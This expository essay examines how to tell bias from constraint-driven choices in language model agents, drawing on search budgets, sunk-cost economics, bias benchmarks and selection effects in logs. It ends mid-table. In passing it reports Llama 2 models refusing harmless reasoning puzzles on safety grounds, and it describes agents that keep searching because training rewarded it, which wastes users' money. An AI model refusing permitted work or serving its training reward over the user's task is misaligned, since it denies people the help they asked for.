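# How to Tell Bias from Rational Response to Constraints in Language Model Decisions

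## What counts as an error and what counts as a constraint

In psychology, a cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a rule of good judgement. Examples include continuing to fund a failing project because of the money already spent, and letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Language models often answer in similar ways when researchers give them the same psychological tests, but these departures can have several causes. With little information or time, the best available choice may be one that a reasoner without those limits would never make. A language model may also repeat whatever its training rewarded, whether or not the user wants it. Anyone trying to correct a model has to distinguish these cases from plain mistakes, because the fix depends on the cause.

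Suppose an agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools, can search a set of documents. It has spent ten steps on a line of inquiry that leads nowhere. The test's designer knows this because they wrote the documents, but the agent has seen only ten failures. It has twelve tool calls left and uses the next one to search along the same line again. Xiao and Yu (2026) put nine models in a similar position in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*.

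That eleventh search can be judged in three ways. It may be the best choice for the task, given what the agent had seen and its remaining budget. If so, the developer should leave the model alone or give it a larger budget. It may instead be the best choice for the training objective (the quantity that training raised or lowered) but the wrong one for the task, in which case the reward needs changing. Or it may be best for neither, which means that the fault lies in how the model reasons, and not in its limits or its reward.

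Each of these verdicts requires a norm, which is a stated rule for which choice is right given a goal, the options and the information. An apparent bias is a systematic departure from a norm that ignores the chooser's limits. Those limits are constraints, such as missing information, a budget of computation or tool calls, or the objective on which developers trained the model. The constrained optimum is the best policy available under the stated constraints, and error is the part of an apparent bias that remains after allowing for them. The verdict can therefore depend on which constraints are stated. For example, a search that earned reward in training but wastes the user's money counts as a constrained optimum if the training objective is listed as a constraint, and as an error if it isn't. Keeping a separate verdict for this case avoids making the classification depend on that choice.

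### When the eleventh search is right

Ten failures are evidence against a line of inquiry, though how strong depends on how thorough each search was. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that the line holds the answer, and let α be the probability that one search finds the answer if it is there. After *k* failed searches, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the next one succeeds at

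$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1 - p + p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose two agents both start with *p* = 0.8. One has a good search tool (α = 0.3), so its chance of success is 24% on the first search and 3% after ten failures. The other has a poor tool (α = 0.1), so its chance starts at 8% and is still 5.8% after ten failures, because a miss is weak evidence when searches usually miss anyway. Suppose also that an untouched line offers each agent a 5% chance on the first try, that every search takes the same resources, and that the two lines are independent. Then the agent with the good tool should leave now, while the agent with the poor tool should leave only after four more failures, even though their transcripts so far could look exactly alike.

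*When Should AI Agents Ask?* states that the formula assumes the agent knows *p* and α or has estimates of them. A real agent may have a bad estimate, and then we have to judge the estimate separately from the choice the agent based on it.

A search agent can also stop and answer. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026) defines the value of continuing as the probability of a correct final answer if the agent may search further, minus the probability if it answers from what it has. Both start from the same saved history, and in the main set-up the agent may run at most three more searches and write at most 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The difference depends on everything the agent does next, including how well it plans its queries and uses the results. An agent that reads documents badly therefore has less to gain from finding them, so the constrained optimum can differ between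 two models with the same question and budget.

### Where a language model's constraints come from

Developers train a language model in stages, each with its own objective, and the user's goal may match none of them. Pretraining gradually adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or whole runs of tool use, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

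Suppose reinforcement learning scored a search agent only on whether its final answer was correct, with no penalty for tool calls and no credit for reporting that the records hold nothing. A search with a 3% chance of success would then always be better than giving up. But a user who pays for each call, or who would like to hear early that the documents are useless, wants the agent to stop. Training could also lead an agent to stick with one lead when others are open. If nearly every training question had its answer at the end of the first promising lead, persistence scored well in training, and a test that puts a dead end there will detect that habit. In both cases, continuing to search is best for the training objective but wrong for the task. Neither case is evidence that any particular model learned this way, and showing that would require looking at how its developers trained it.

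Other constraints apply while the model is answering. The model works from its context, the text available to it, which includes earlier steps and tool results and has a maximum length. Developers and users also cap the tokens that the model may write and the tool calls that it may make. These limits interact because every search adds text to the context. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) measured both search calls and context use. The most accurate agent in the comparison, GLM 5.1, made a median of 14 search calls per question and used about 52,000 tokens of context. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, made 33 calls and used 86,000 tokens. A third agent, Tongyi-DR, ended 38% of its runs with no answer, almost always because the context overflowed. For such an agent, one more search carries some risk of never answering.

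Language model agents commonly stop too early or go on too long. *SearchAuditor* (2026), an analysis of failed runs by eight agents, found that search agents rarely halt after going wrong, and that the median number of tool calls in a failed run ranged from 5 to 75 across agents. Among agents that searched little, 29% to 33% of failures came from never retrieving the decisive evidence. Among those that searched a lot, the share was 16% to 19%, and more of their failures came from misusing the evidence, e.g., mishandling candidate answers or forgetting a condition in the question. Another search is therefore probably more useful to an agent that searches little. This pattern is rough because it comes from only eight agents, but it is evidence against any fixed rule about how much searching is too much.

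### Rationality for limited choosers

The idea that a good choice should be defined partly by the chooser's limits is much older than language models. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that real people can't weigh every option and every probability, as economic theory supposed they could. His alternative, bounded rationality, holds that a sensible way of deciding must suit both the environment and the decider's mental limits. His best-known example is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) illustrates it with a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five. One of those five might be better, but whether she chose badly depends on how much time and effort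 checking them would have taken.

In *Is human cognition adaptive?* (1991), the psychologist John Anderson asked whether one can predict the output of human cognition by assuming that it is an optimal response to the demands of its environment. His method, rational analysis, has six steps. The researcher specifies the system's goals, models the environment to which it has adapted, assumes as little as possible about computational limits, derives the optimal behaviour, compares it with the evidence and, if the predictions fail, revises the assumptions and repeats the process. The last step invites the charge that with enough revision any behaviour can be called optimal. Chater and Oaksford, in *The Rational Analysis of Mind and Behavior*, argued that the programme leads to a radical reinterpretation of experiments on human reasoning. According to Lieder and Griffiths, rational analyses explained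 several biases by showing that the laboratory task differed from the environment to which people's strategies had adapted, or that people were pursuing a different goal from the one the experimenter assumed. Both explanations also apply to a language model whose training questions differ from its test questions.

Rational analysis keeps computational limits to a minimum. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian put them at the centre. A perfectly rational agent, as Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), define it, always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has perceived. No such agent exists in any but trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time and the world moves on meanwhile. A chess program that finds the right move 10<sup>50</sup> times too late has not played well. They therefore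 moved the standard from actions to programs. Fix a machine *M* and a set of environments **E**; the bounded-optimal program is the one that does best on average, among all the programs that *M* can run:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Their small worked cases show that the best program depends on the exact constraint. Three decision procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the deadline is known to be six seconds, the best program runs the 0.5 procedure, and a scorer who compared its answer with that of the 0.7 procedure would record a shortfall that the machine could not have avoided. If the deadline is known to be eight seconds, the 0.7 procedure is best. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, the 0.7 procedure on its own has an expected quality of only 0.21, because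 it usually doesn't finish in time, while the 0.5 procedure on its own has an expected quality of 0.25. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount, the best program runs the procedure with the highest value after that reduction.

Even the best program an agent can run will make some bad searches. So when we judge programs, one wasted search does not show that the agent's policy falls short of the constrained optimum. Showing that it does requires many cases and a better policy that the same model could have run under the same budget.

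Lieder and Griffiths brought this idea back to psychology under the name of resource rationality. In their formula the best procedure *h*\* is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting the expected cost of running it, among the procedures *H* that the chooser can carry out:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h]$$

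The cost is an opportunity cost: time and effort spent on one decision are not available for the next. For the search agent, let a correct answer be worth 1. Repeating the familiar search has a 6% chance of success and costs 0.01, which leaves 0.05. Rereading all ten results and planning a new approach would raise the chance to 10%, but the thinking and the call together cost 0.06, which leaves 0.04. The repeat wins. Halve the price of the agent's thinking and the plan wins. (These numbers, again, are invented.)

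People don't have to solve this equation each time they make a choice. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, development and learning have already mostly solved it and left people with simple rules that work well and take little effort. They also relax the standard so that a rule need only be the best given the information obtained so far about the environment. In a language model, training would have to produce such rules, and nothing guarantees that it did.

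Resource rationality allows for limited time, but a decision can still fall short of it. Lieder and Griffiths report that in simple perceptual judgements, people gather more evidence before they commit than the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy requires. Psychologists have often concluded the opposite, that people think too little and decide too fast. Lieder and Griffiths offer resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and say that they did not design it as a new standard for judging people. Using it to grade language models goes beyond their claim, and anyone who does so has to defend how heavily the formula penalizes the use of resources and which procedures it includes.

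### Four explanations of a gap

Psychologists argued for decades over what it means when people's answers differ from the norm. Keith Stanovich and Richard West grouped the explanations other than irrationality into four kinds. The person may have had a momentary lapse of attention or memory, or may face a stable computational limit. The experimenter may have applied the wrong norm. Or the person may have understood the task differently and given a good answer to another question.

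All four have a counterpart in the search agent. Text generation usually involves some randomness, so the eleventh search may be a slip that the model would not repeat on a rerun. The context may have grown so long that the model no longer makes good use of the ten failures recorded in it, which is a computational limit. The designer's norm may be wrong, for instance if it requires any agent to switch after ten failures, when the agent with the poor tool had good reason to stay. And if the user wrote "look through the supplier's records", the model may have taken this as an instruction to search only those records.

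A computational limit can prevent a model from making the ideal choice, but the model may still have done worse than the limit allowed. For example, an agent with a crowded context might have been able to write itself a short note after each failure and consult it later. If it could easily have done so, its choice was not the best for the task even given the limit, and perhaps not the best for the training objective either.

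Slips are the easiest of the four to check. They are random, so they should not recur on the same items or correlate across different tasks. Stanovich and West found that students who departed from the norm on one reasoning task tended to depart from it on others too, which counts against slips as the general explanation for people. With a language model, one can check for slips by repeating the prompt. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave twelve classic tasks ten times each to seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. They defined rationality as reasoning by the rules of logic and probability. The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. GPT-4, the best of them, reached the correct answer by correct reasoning in 69.2% of cases. Most wrong answers did not resemble the usual human ones. GPT-3.5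 had the highest share of recognisably human errors, at 21.7%.

Some of those failures look like plain slips. Google's Bard correctly explained that it should turn over two letters to solve one puzzle, but then named only one of them as its answer. Others look like products of training. The largest Llama 2 model gave no answer in 41.7% of cases, and its replies resembled those of the smaller Llama 2 models, which had mostly refused on ethical grounds until the experimenters removed a default instruction to be safe and harmless. Refusing to do a card puzzle is useless for the task, but a safety objective may well have rewarded it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi counted these replies separately, which avoided mixing them with bad logic as a simple tally of right and wrong would have done.

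### What a bias score measures

Most large test sets for bias in language models compare each answer with a norm that ignores constraints. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest, testing 45 models for eight biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenario templates, filled each in 25 ways, and presented every version at five levels of detail. This gave 27,500 prompts per model at each randomness setting and more than 2.8 million answers in all. A program inferred the model's choice from each free-form reply and classed it as biased, unbiased or unrelated. A model's resistance score is one minus its share of biased answers, so an unrelated answer raises the score as much as an unbiased one. The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini, the most resistant model, to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the least resistant.

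How much such a percentage means depends on the norm used to judge each item, which varies a good deal. One example offers a choice between two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. The first saves 89% of patients, and no plausible goal or background knowledge makes the second the better choice. A model that picks the second surgeon has made an error, though it may have erred because it answered without doing the subtraction.

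The example for prospect theory (the theory that losses weigh more than equal gains) is less secure. The choice is between a sure 100 coins and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and the battery scores choosing the sure 100 as biased. But a player who needs 100 coins to stay in the game is certain to get them with the first option and has only an 80% chance with the gamble. The norm holds if the goal is to maximise the average number of coins, but the question as printed doesn't state that goal.

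One item tests for representativeness, the habit of judging likelihood by resemblance to a type. The model must pick who is more likely to be a photographer: casually dressed Benjamin, formally dressed James, or either. Gemma 2-9B's answer was Benjamin, with the remark that clothing has no definitive link with profession. Knipper and colleagues class this as stereotyping and treat "it could be either" as the unbiased answer. But even without a definitive link, Benjamin is the better guess if photographers dress casually even slightly more often than other people do. He would be the wrong answer if clothes carry no information about jobs, or if the user wanted the model not to guess about people from their looks. The score does not distinguish these possibilities from a failure to reason.

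The results may indicate which norms are doubtful. An old suggestion in the psychology of reasoning is that people should move toward the correct norm as they understand a problem better, and if they don't, we may begin to doubt the norm. Within the Qwen2.5 family, resistance to framing (the bias in the surgeon example) rises from 0.30 in the smallest model to 0.56 in the largest, while resistance to representativeness barely changes, going from 0.43 to 0.41. We would expect this pattern if larger models get better at subtraction but still, quite reasonably, treat clothes as a clue. However, this is weak evidence, because the pattern could also come from stereotypes that models of every size absorb from the training text, and o4-mini reaches 0.72 on representativeness.

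Adding detail to the prompt also changed the answers, again for reasons that are unclear. Average resistance to availability bias (judging a danger by how easily an example comes to mind) rose from 0.72 with the barest prompts to 0.87 with much fuller ones. The fuller prompts gave more background, which would help if the model had lacked information. They also included instructions to be objective and accurate, which may have changed how the model interpreted the user's request. Under either explanation, part of the apparent bias with the barest prompts was due as much to the prompt as to the model.

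None of the eight biases concerns money or effort already spent, and every item is a single question with no tool budget to manage. The search agent's budget shrinks with every step, and ten failures may or may not be a good reason to give up. A norm for this case therefore has to specify what the agent can infer from past failures about the remaining searches.

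## When it is right to continue after a loss

When economists decide whether to continue something that is going badly, their standard rule is to count only the costs and benefits still to come. Money that nobody can recover is a sunk cost, and it is gone whatever the chooser does next. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer wrote in 1985 that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". One of their examples of breaking this rule is watching a bad film to the end because you have already paid for a ticket and watched several minutes.

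Written out, the rule is to stay with the current course when

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{stay}} - C_{\text{stay}} \mid I] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{leave}} - C_{\text{leave}} \mid I]$$

where *B* and *C* are benefits and costs from now on and *I* is everything the chooser knows. Past spending has no term of its own, because it would appear on both sides and cancel. It can still change the terms that are there. It may have lowered the cost of finishing, it may be part of *I*, or it may have used up money that the alternative would need. A chooser who continues for one of these reasons is following the rule. The sunk-cost effect is the extra continuation that past spending causes when future prospects are equal, so anyone who wants to detect it has to hold those prospects fixed.

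### Work already done

Suppose an agent gains 10 points if it completes a task and loses 1 point for every step it takes. It is halfway along a six-step route that works with probability 0.6, and it won't find out whether the route works until the end. It then discovers another six-step route that works with probability 0.8. With three steps left, the old route has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 points. The new one has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 6 = 2 points. The agent should stay on the old route, although it would have picked the new one if it had known about both at the start, when the old route's expected value was 0.6 × 10 − 6 = 0 points.

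The agent is right to stay because of the progress it has made, not because of the steps it has used. If a fault had wiped out the first three steps, the agent would have used just as many but would again have six to go on the old route, so it should switch. We therefore can't tell whether the agent chose well if we know only that it used three steps and then turned down a better route.

### Past spending as evidence

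In some tasks, failure raises the chance that the next attempt will succeed, unlike in the search example, where each failure lowered it. Suppose a job takes between one and ten steps, with each number equally likely. The chance that the next step finishes it is 10% at the start and 50% after eight steps without success, because only two possibilities remain. *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) lists informational content among the reasons it can be rational to respond to sunk costs.

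Past spending can also be evidence about something the chooser once knew but has forgotten. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) describes an investor who estimates a project's value *X*, pays *c*<sub>1</sub> to begin it and later learns the cost *c*<sub>2</sub> of finishing. If the investor remembers *X*, they should finish whenever *c*<sub>2</sub> is no more than *X*, regardless of *c*<sub>1</sub>. But if they have forgotten *X* and remember *c*<sub>1</sub>, a high *c*<sub>1</sub> suggests that *X* was high too, because nobody would have paid a lot to start a poor project.

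Suppose a project's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. The agent knew the value when it started, expected no further cost, and would have paid 8 only if the value was at least 8. It has since forgotten the value, and an unforeseen bill of 12 arrives. If it ignored the earlier payment, it would estimate the value at 10 and quit. But because it remembers paying 8, it can infer that the value is between 8 and 20. The expected value is then 14, so the bill is worth paying. If it had paid only 2, the estimate would be 11 and it should quit. To an observer, the agent seems to be committing the sunk cost fallacy, because it is more willing to continue the more it has already paid. Its policy is still the best available given what it remembers, although in a third of the cases where it paid 8, it finishes a project worth less than 12, which an agent with full memory would have dropped.

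Baliga and Ely's investor also foresees that there will be a second bill, though not how large. This links the two decisions. The investor begins projects worth at least $\bar X$ and finishes those whose remaining cost is at most $\bar c$, where

$$\bar X = \frac{c_1}{F(\bar c)} + \mathbb{E}[c_2 \mid c_2 \le \bar c], \qquad \bar c = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \ge \bar X]$$

and $F(\bar c)$ is the probability that the second bill is small enough to pay. If that bill is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, these equations imply that an investor who paid 1 to begin should pay up to 14.3 to finish, and one who paid 4 should pay up to 16.6. Baliga and Ely prove that a larger sunk cost makes completion more likely whenever the cost of starting is independent of the project's value.

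When past and future costs are related, a high past cost can instead be a reason to stop. An oil company that paid a lot to dig its first wells may have learned that extraction will be expensive too, so it should be more willing to stop. Baliga and Ely call this the pro-rata effect, and cite a survey in which petroleum geologists became less willing to continue a project as the number of dry wells rose from one to four. The opposite is the Concorde effect, named after the airliner that Britain and France continued to fund when they knew it would lose money.

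Baliga and Ely also ran an experiment in which participants learned a project's profit and the cost of starting it, and later the cost of finishing it, which was unrelated to the starting cost. When participants could see all the figures, they tended to give up more readily after an expensive start. When they had to remember the profit, the tendency reversed, and they were on average roughly 20% to 30% more likely to finish after a large initial cost than after a small one. The reversal supports the memory theory. The theory does not directly explain why participants with full information gave up more readily after an expensive start, because they had nothing to infer from the starting cost. Baliga and Ely suggest that these participants brought in a habit from situations in which a high early cost usually means that a project will overrun. If so, the habit may be sensible in general, but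 it was an error in this experiment.

A language model agent can be in the same position as the forgetful investor. In long runs, developers often replace the early part of the context with a summary, which may record that the agent spent forty calls on one supplier's documents but not why it chose that supplier. The forty calls are some evidence that the choice was good, provided that the agent had good information when it made them. An agent that still has the whole record can check the reasons, so it has much less reason to rely on the number of calls.

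### Reputation, options and shrinking budgets

McAfee and colleagues also give reputation and limits on money and time as reasons to continue. Baliga and Ely describe models in which someone who reverses an initial investment loses reputation because others infer that the investment was poor. A manager may then do better by finishing a mediocre project than by admitting a mistake, even if the company would be better off without the project. The manager is like a language model whose choice is best for the training objective but wrong for the user's task.

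A limit on money or time matters because an agent may have already used too much to complete the alternative. Suppose a fault has wiped out the agent's progress on the old route, so that both routes need six steps. The new route is better, but if the agent has only five steps left in its budget, it can't finish either and should stop. If instead it needs three more steps on the old route and has five left, it can complete only the old route, and should stay on it even if the new route were certain to work.

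Continuing may also preserve the option to finish a project later. Suppose that keeping a project alive for another month costs 2, after which the firm will learn whether finishing it would bring a gain of 10 (a 30% chance) or a loss of 8 (a 70% chance). If the firm had to finish either way, it would expect to lose 4.6 and should quit now. But if it can wait and quit on bad news, it expects to gain 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so it should continue for the month. Closing the project now would give up this option if reopening it meant paying the entry cost again. The original spending matters here because it bought the option. The same reasoning can justify one more search by an agent, if the result will settle whether the line of inquiry is worth pursuing.

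Some persistence may serve a goal that the stated payoff leaves out. In *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018) let 106 participants try to win money with either a solution they had developed themselves or an alternative that was more likely to win. More of them chose their own solution. Domeier and colleagues think this satisfied a psychological need, and they focus on the need to feel competent. The choice would then be reasonable for someone who cares about feeling competent as well as money. But, as with rational analysis, this explanation is weak without separate evidence that the chooser has the goal.

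One bias may also compensate for another. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a runner near the end of a marathon, who may give too much weight to the pain of the next few miles. Telling her that she has come too far to stop now is poor economic reasoning, but it could lead her to the decision she would have made with a more balanced view of the future. Removing only the sunk-cost effect would make her decisions worse.

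### When others rely on the plan

Changing course can also disrupt people who have arranged their work around the old plan. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models this formally. It is a theoretical preprint, dated November 2026, from an author at an investment firm focused on AI, and it reports no test on deployed agents.

The model starts when part of an agent's plan stops working, for instance because an airline cancels a flight. The agent may repair the plan, write a new one, or abandon the goal. The plan has *n* actions left. The depth of the damage, *d*, is the share of those actions that the agent must check again, counting the broken ones and everything that depends on them. The payoffs from repairing, replanning and abandoning are

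$$U_R(d) = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma\,\delta_R(d)\,n$$

$$U_P = V - c_P - \sigma\,\delta_P\,n$$

$$U_A = W$$

Here *V* is the value of the best plan available after the disruption, and Δ(*d*) is how far the repaired plan falls short of it. *c*<sub>R</sub>(*d*) and *c*<sub>P</sub> are the effort of making the repair and of making a new plan. The δ terms measure how much each revision changes the plan, per action, and σ is the loss each unit of change causes the people and other agents who rely on the plan. *W* is the value of giving up, which might mean handing the task to a human. The formulas leave out what the agent has already put into the original plan. The old plan has an advantage only because repairing it may take little effort and because others depend on it.

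Repair gets worse as the damage gets deeper, while the value of a new plan stays the same. The best policy is therefore to repair damage up to a threshold depth and, beyond that, to replan, or to abandon the goal if a new plan is worth less than *W*. Tewari's baseline for the figures sets *n* = 30, *V* = 40, *c*<sub>P</sub> = 3 and δ<sub>P</sub> = 0.8, with *c*<sub>R</sub> = 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup>, Δ = 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> and δ<sub>R</sub> = 0.25*d*. With *W* = 20, the formulas give the following values.

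| Price of change (σ) | Repair, when half the plan needs checking | New plan | Repair is better up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | *d* = 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 | *d* = 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 31.9 | 20.2 | every depth |

At a depth of one half, the repaired plan is 2.8 worse in quality than a new one and saves only 0.4 in planning effort. If nobody relies on the plan, the agent should replace it. Once the penalty for changing the plan passes 0.12, the agent should keep the repaired plan. If giving up is worth 30 instead of 20 and the penalty is 0.3, a new plan is worth only 29.8, so the agent should repair up to a depth of about 0.69 and give up the task beyond that.

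Two agents that each suffer one broken step can be right to respond differently, because the best response also depends on how the plan's actions are linked. If a plan's thirty actions form a single chain in which each depends on the one before, a random break forces the agent to check 15.5 actions on average, or about half the plan. If they form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5, which is less than a fifth. When nobody relies on the plan, the agent should make a new plan in the first case and repair the old one in the second.

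Checking how deep the damage goes also uses resources, and Tewari works out when it is worthwhile. Suppose nobody relies on the plan and the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Checking first is worth about 1.2, because the agent should repair at 0.1 and replan at 0.5. If the depth is either 0.5 or 0.9, checking is worth nothing, because the agent should replan in both cases. So an agent that discards its plan without checking the damage may be acting sensibly.

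When disruptions keep coming and every revision has a fixed cost, the best policy is to leave mismatches alone while they stay within a small range, even though the agent would replace the plan if a new one were free. Tewari also assumes that each repair makes the plan more awkward to run. Under that assumption, the agent should rebuild the plan instead of repairing it once the accumulated awkwardness outweighs the extra cost of starting again.

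Some behaviour that looks stubborn is therefore the best choice under the agent's constraints. But as the effort of making a new plan approaches zero, the only strong reason to keep a damaged plan is a penalty for changing it, although an agent that can repair small faults without effort may as well do so. Language models can often write a new plan with little effort, so these constraints are unlikely to justify keeping a damaged plan when an agent works alone and nobody else has seen the plan.

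The model has little empirical support. Tewari cites a 2026 benchmark of travel-planning agents in which repair methods preserved 86% to 92% of an itinerary and replanning preserved 57% to 65%. This is consistent with the assumption that repairs disturb a plan less than replanning does, but Tewari did not fit any parameter to the data. Tewari describes σ as a policy choice made by whoever runs the agent. It has to be fixed before the agent acts, because an evaluator who set it afterward could justify almost any refusal to change course.

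### How selection imitates a sunk-cost effect

So far the question has been whether a chooser with known reasons should continue. Researchers usually don't know the reasons and have to infer them from many choices, which creates a problem even when every chooser considers only future outcomes.

People can seem more likely to keep waiting for a reward once they have already waited, even if they give no weight to the time spent. Suppose that on half of trials a person will tolerate a remaining wait of at most 5 seconds, and on the other half, up to 30 seconds. When trials start with 10 seconds to go, the person leaves on the impatient half, so 50% end in a reward. When trials start with 20 seconds to go, the person also leaves the impatient half at the start. Only patient trials are still running with 10 seconds left, so 100% of those end in a reward. Having waited 10 seconds appears to double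 the chance of staying because the impatient trials have already ended.

Baliga and Ely give a similar warning about investment data. A fully rational investor will appear to show the Concorde effect unless the data perfectly measure what each project was worth to the investor, because the expensive projects that went ahead were better on average. They add that field experiments can have the same selection problem. Even randomizing prices solves it only if buyers committed before they learned the price, since otherwise those who agree to pay full price are likely to want the product more.

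The same issue led to a dispute about animals. In a 2018 study, Brian Sweis and colleagues reported that mice, rats and humans all respond to sunk costs. The rodents ran around a ring of four "restaurants", each with a different flavour of food. At each one, a tone signalled how long they would have to wait, from 1 to 30 seconds. Humans did a similar task with short videos and a download bar. Time was limited, so waiting for one reward meant giving up others. In the main version, subjects first accepted or skipped an offer. If they accepted, the countdown began, and they could quit at any moment.

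The test compared trials with the same time left but different times already waited. For example, a mouse that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer and one that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer both have 10 seconds left. In all three species, subjects that had waited longer were more likely to stay to the end. Time spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect, which the researchers took as a sign that sunk costs affect decisions only after a commitment.

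Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, objected that the two mice are not comparable. Accepting 25 seconds takes more motivation than accepting 15, so the trials with more time behind them are also trials with a keener mouse. This is attrition bias, which clinical researchers know from trials in which patients drop out at different rates. To show that it was enough to produce the pattern, Ott and colleagues simulated an agent that never considers past waiting. Its willingness to wait, *W*, starts near 18 seconds and varies randomly from trial to trial. It accepts an offer of *O* seconds if *W*<sub>0</sub> > *O*. While it waits, *W* drifts up or down at random each second, and it quits when

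$$W_t < O - t$$

that is, when its willingness falls below the time still to go. Over a million simulated trials, this agent reproduced the pattern that Sweis and colleagues had treated as the mark of a sunk-cost effect.

Redish and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the 2018 study, replied with simulations. They changed the agent so that it accepted every offer, which removed the selection at the start. The bias in starting willingness shrank, but the apparent sunk-cost effect remained as strong or grew. They then varied the two sources of randomness in 36 combinations and found no linear relation between the bias in starting willingness and the size of the effect. The effect disappeared when they prevented both the quitting threshold from falling and *W* from drifting upward. They concluded that Ott and colleagues had built a sunk-cost effect into the model, because both features make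 quitting less likely as time passes.

The critics seem to have the better argument here. In their model, two agents with the same current willingness and the same time left are equally likely to stay, however long each has waited. The threshold falls because less waiting remains, not because of the time already spent. Selection also remains in the simulation where agents accept everything, because agents whose willingness drifts down still quit, leaving those whose willingness drifted up. Ott and colleagues had named this drift as a second source of the bias. Redish and colleagues measured attrition only in the starting value *W*<sub>0</sub>, so their measure would miss it.

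Their comparison with real animals is a stronger reply. They used each animal's choices to accept or skip to estimate how much its starting willingness varied, and checked whether Ott and colleagues' model could reproduce its behaviour while waiting. In every data set, the model failed to match the size of the effect, the basic relation between time left and quitting, or both. They also report that the effect vanished in people who had to watch for a colour change on a button while they waited, and was weaker in rats that could predict the delay. In most of the data sets, the effect appeared mainly when a subject had accepted a worse deal than it usually would, but this finding is less decisive because the model showed the same pattern when they simulated it.

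The simple selection model therefore probably doesn't fully explain what the animals did. The original comparison is still weak evidence for a sunk-cost effect, since an agent that ignores the past can produce the same result. Ott and colleagues proposed a better experiment that replaces the remaining wait with a new, randomly chosen one at a random moment. In their simulations, this change removed the apparent effect, which came back when they gave the agent a real tendency to value a reward more with each second waited. But the design assumes that the new offer makes the animal evaluate the wait afresh. If mice that were keen before the new offer stay keen after it, those still waiting after 20 seconds will be keener than average whatever the new offer is.

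### Reading agent logs

Records of language model agents in ordinary use have the same weakness. Suppose a company pools equal numbers of runs from two search agents. After each failed search, one agent gives up half the time and the other a tenth of the time, no matter how many searches have already failed. In the pooled log, 30% of runs stop after the first failure. Only 12% of the runs that reach a sixth failure stop there, because almost all of them belong to the persistent agent, so failure appears to make agents more committed.

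Separating the two agents solves this case, but one model can produce a similar mixture. Some users ask for a thorough search and others want a quick answer. Some runs turn up a promising result early, and randomness in the model's output leads it to plan more persistently in some runs than in others. Comparing only runs with the same number of tool calls left doesn't fix the problem, because if those runs have used different numbers of calls, they must have started with different budgets. Users probably give larger budgets to questions that matter more to them, and the agent may be right to try harder on those.

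The outcomes in a log can also mislead. An agent stops searching once it finds the answer, so the longest runs are mostly those in which the answer was hard to find or missing. In hindsight, these runs look like a series of foolish decisions, even if each search had a good enough chance of success when the agent made it.

Researchers can write a language model's history themselves, which is impossible with a rat. They can randomly assign the same model contexts that report different amounts of past spending but the same work left, evidence so far and remaining budget. Sunk-cost tests that use these matched contexts avoid selection altogether. Unless the context states the project's prospects outright, the amount spent may still be evidence of how good the project is, as it was for the forgetful investor.

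## Why choices alone cannot separate error from constraint

Matched contexts remove the selection problem, but another problem would remain even if we knew everything an agent would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe it for people in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what a person wants from what they do. The usual method assumes that the person chooses well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the program has to work out both what the person wants and how well they pursue it.

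### One set of choices, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a chooser with three objects. The reward *R* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The policy π lists the action that the chooser takes in each situation. The planner *p* turns a reward into a policy, so it contains all of the chooser's good reasoning, shortcuts and biases. Any pair of planner and reward explains the policy if

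$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer knows all of π, including what the chooser would do in situations that never come up, but knows nothing else. Watching the chooser for longer therefore can't help.

The table applies this to a search agent that can either search the same line of inquiry again or switch to a new one. Each reward column lists the value of the same line first and that of the new line second.

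| Situation | Agent's choice | Fitted reward | Negated reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search has failed | Same line | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 |
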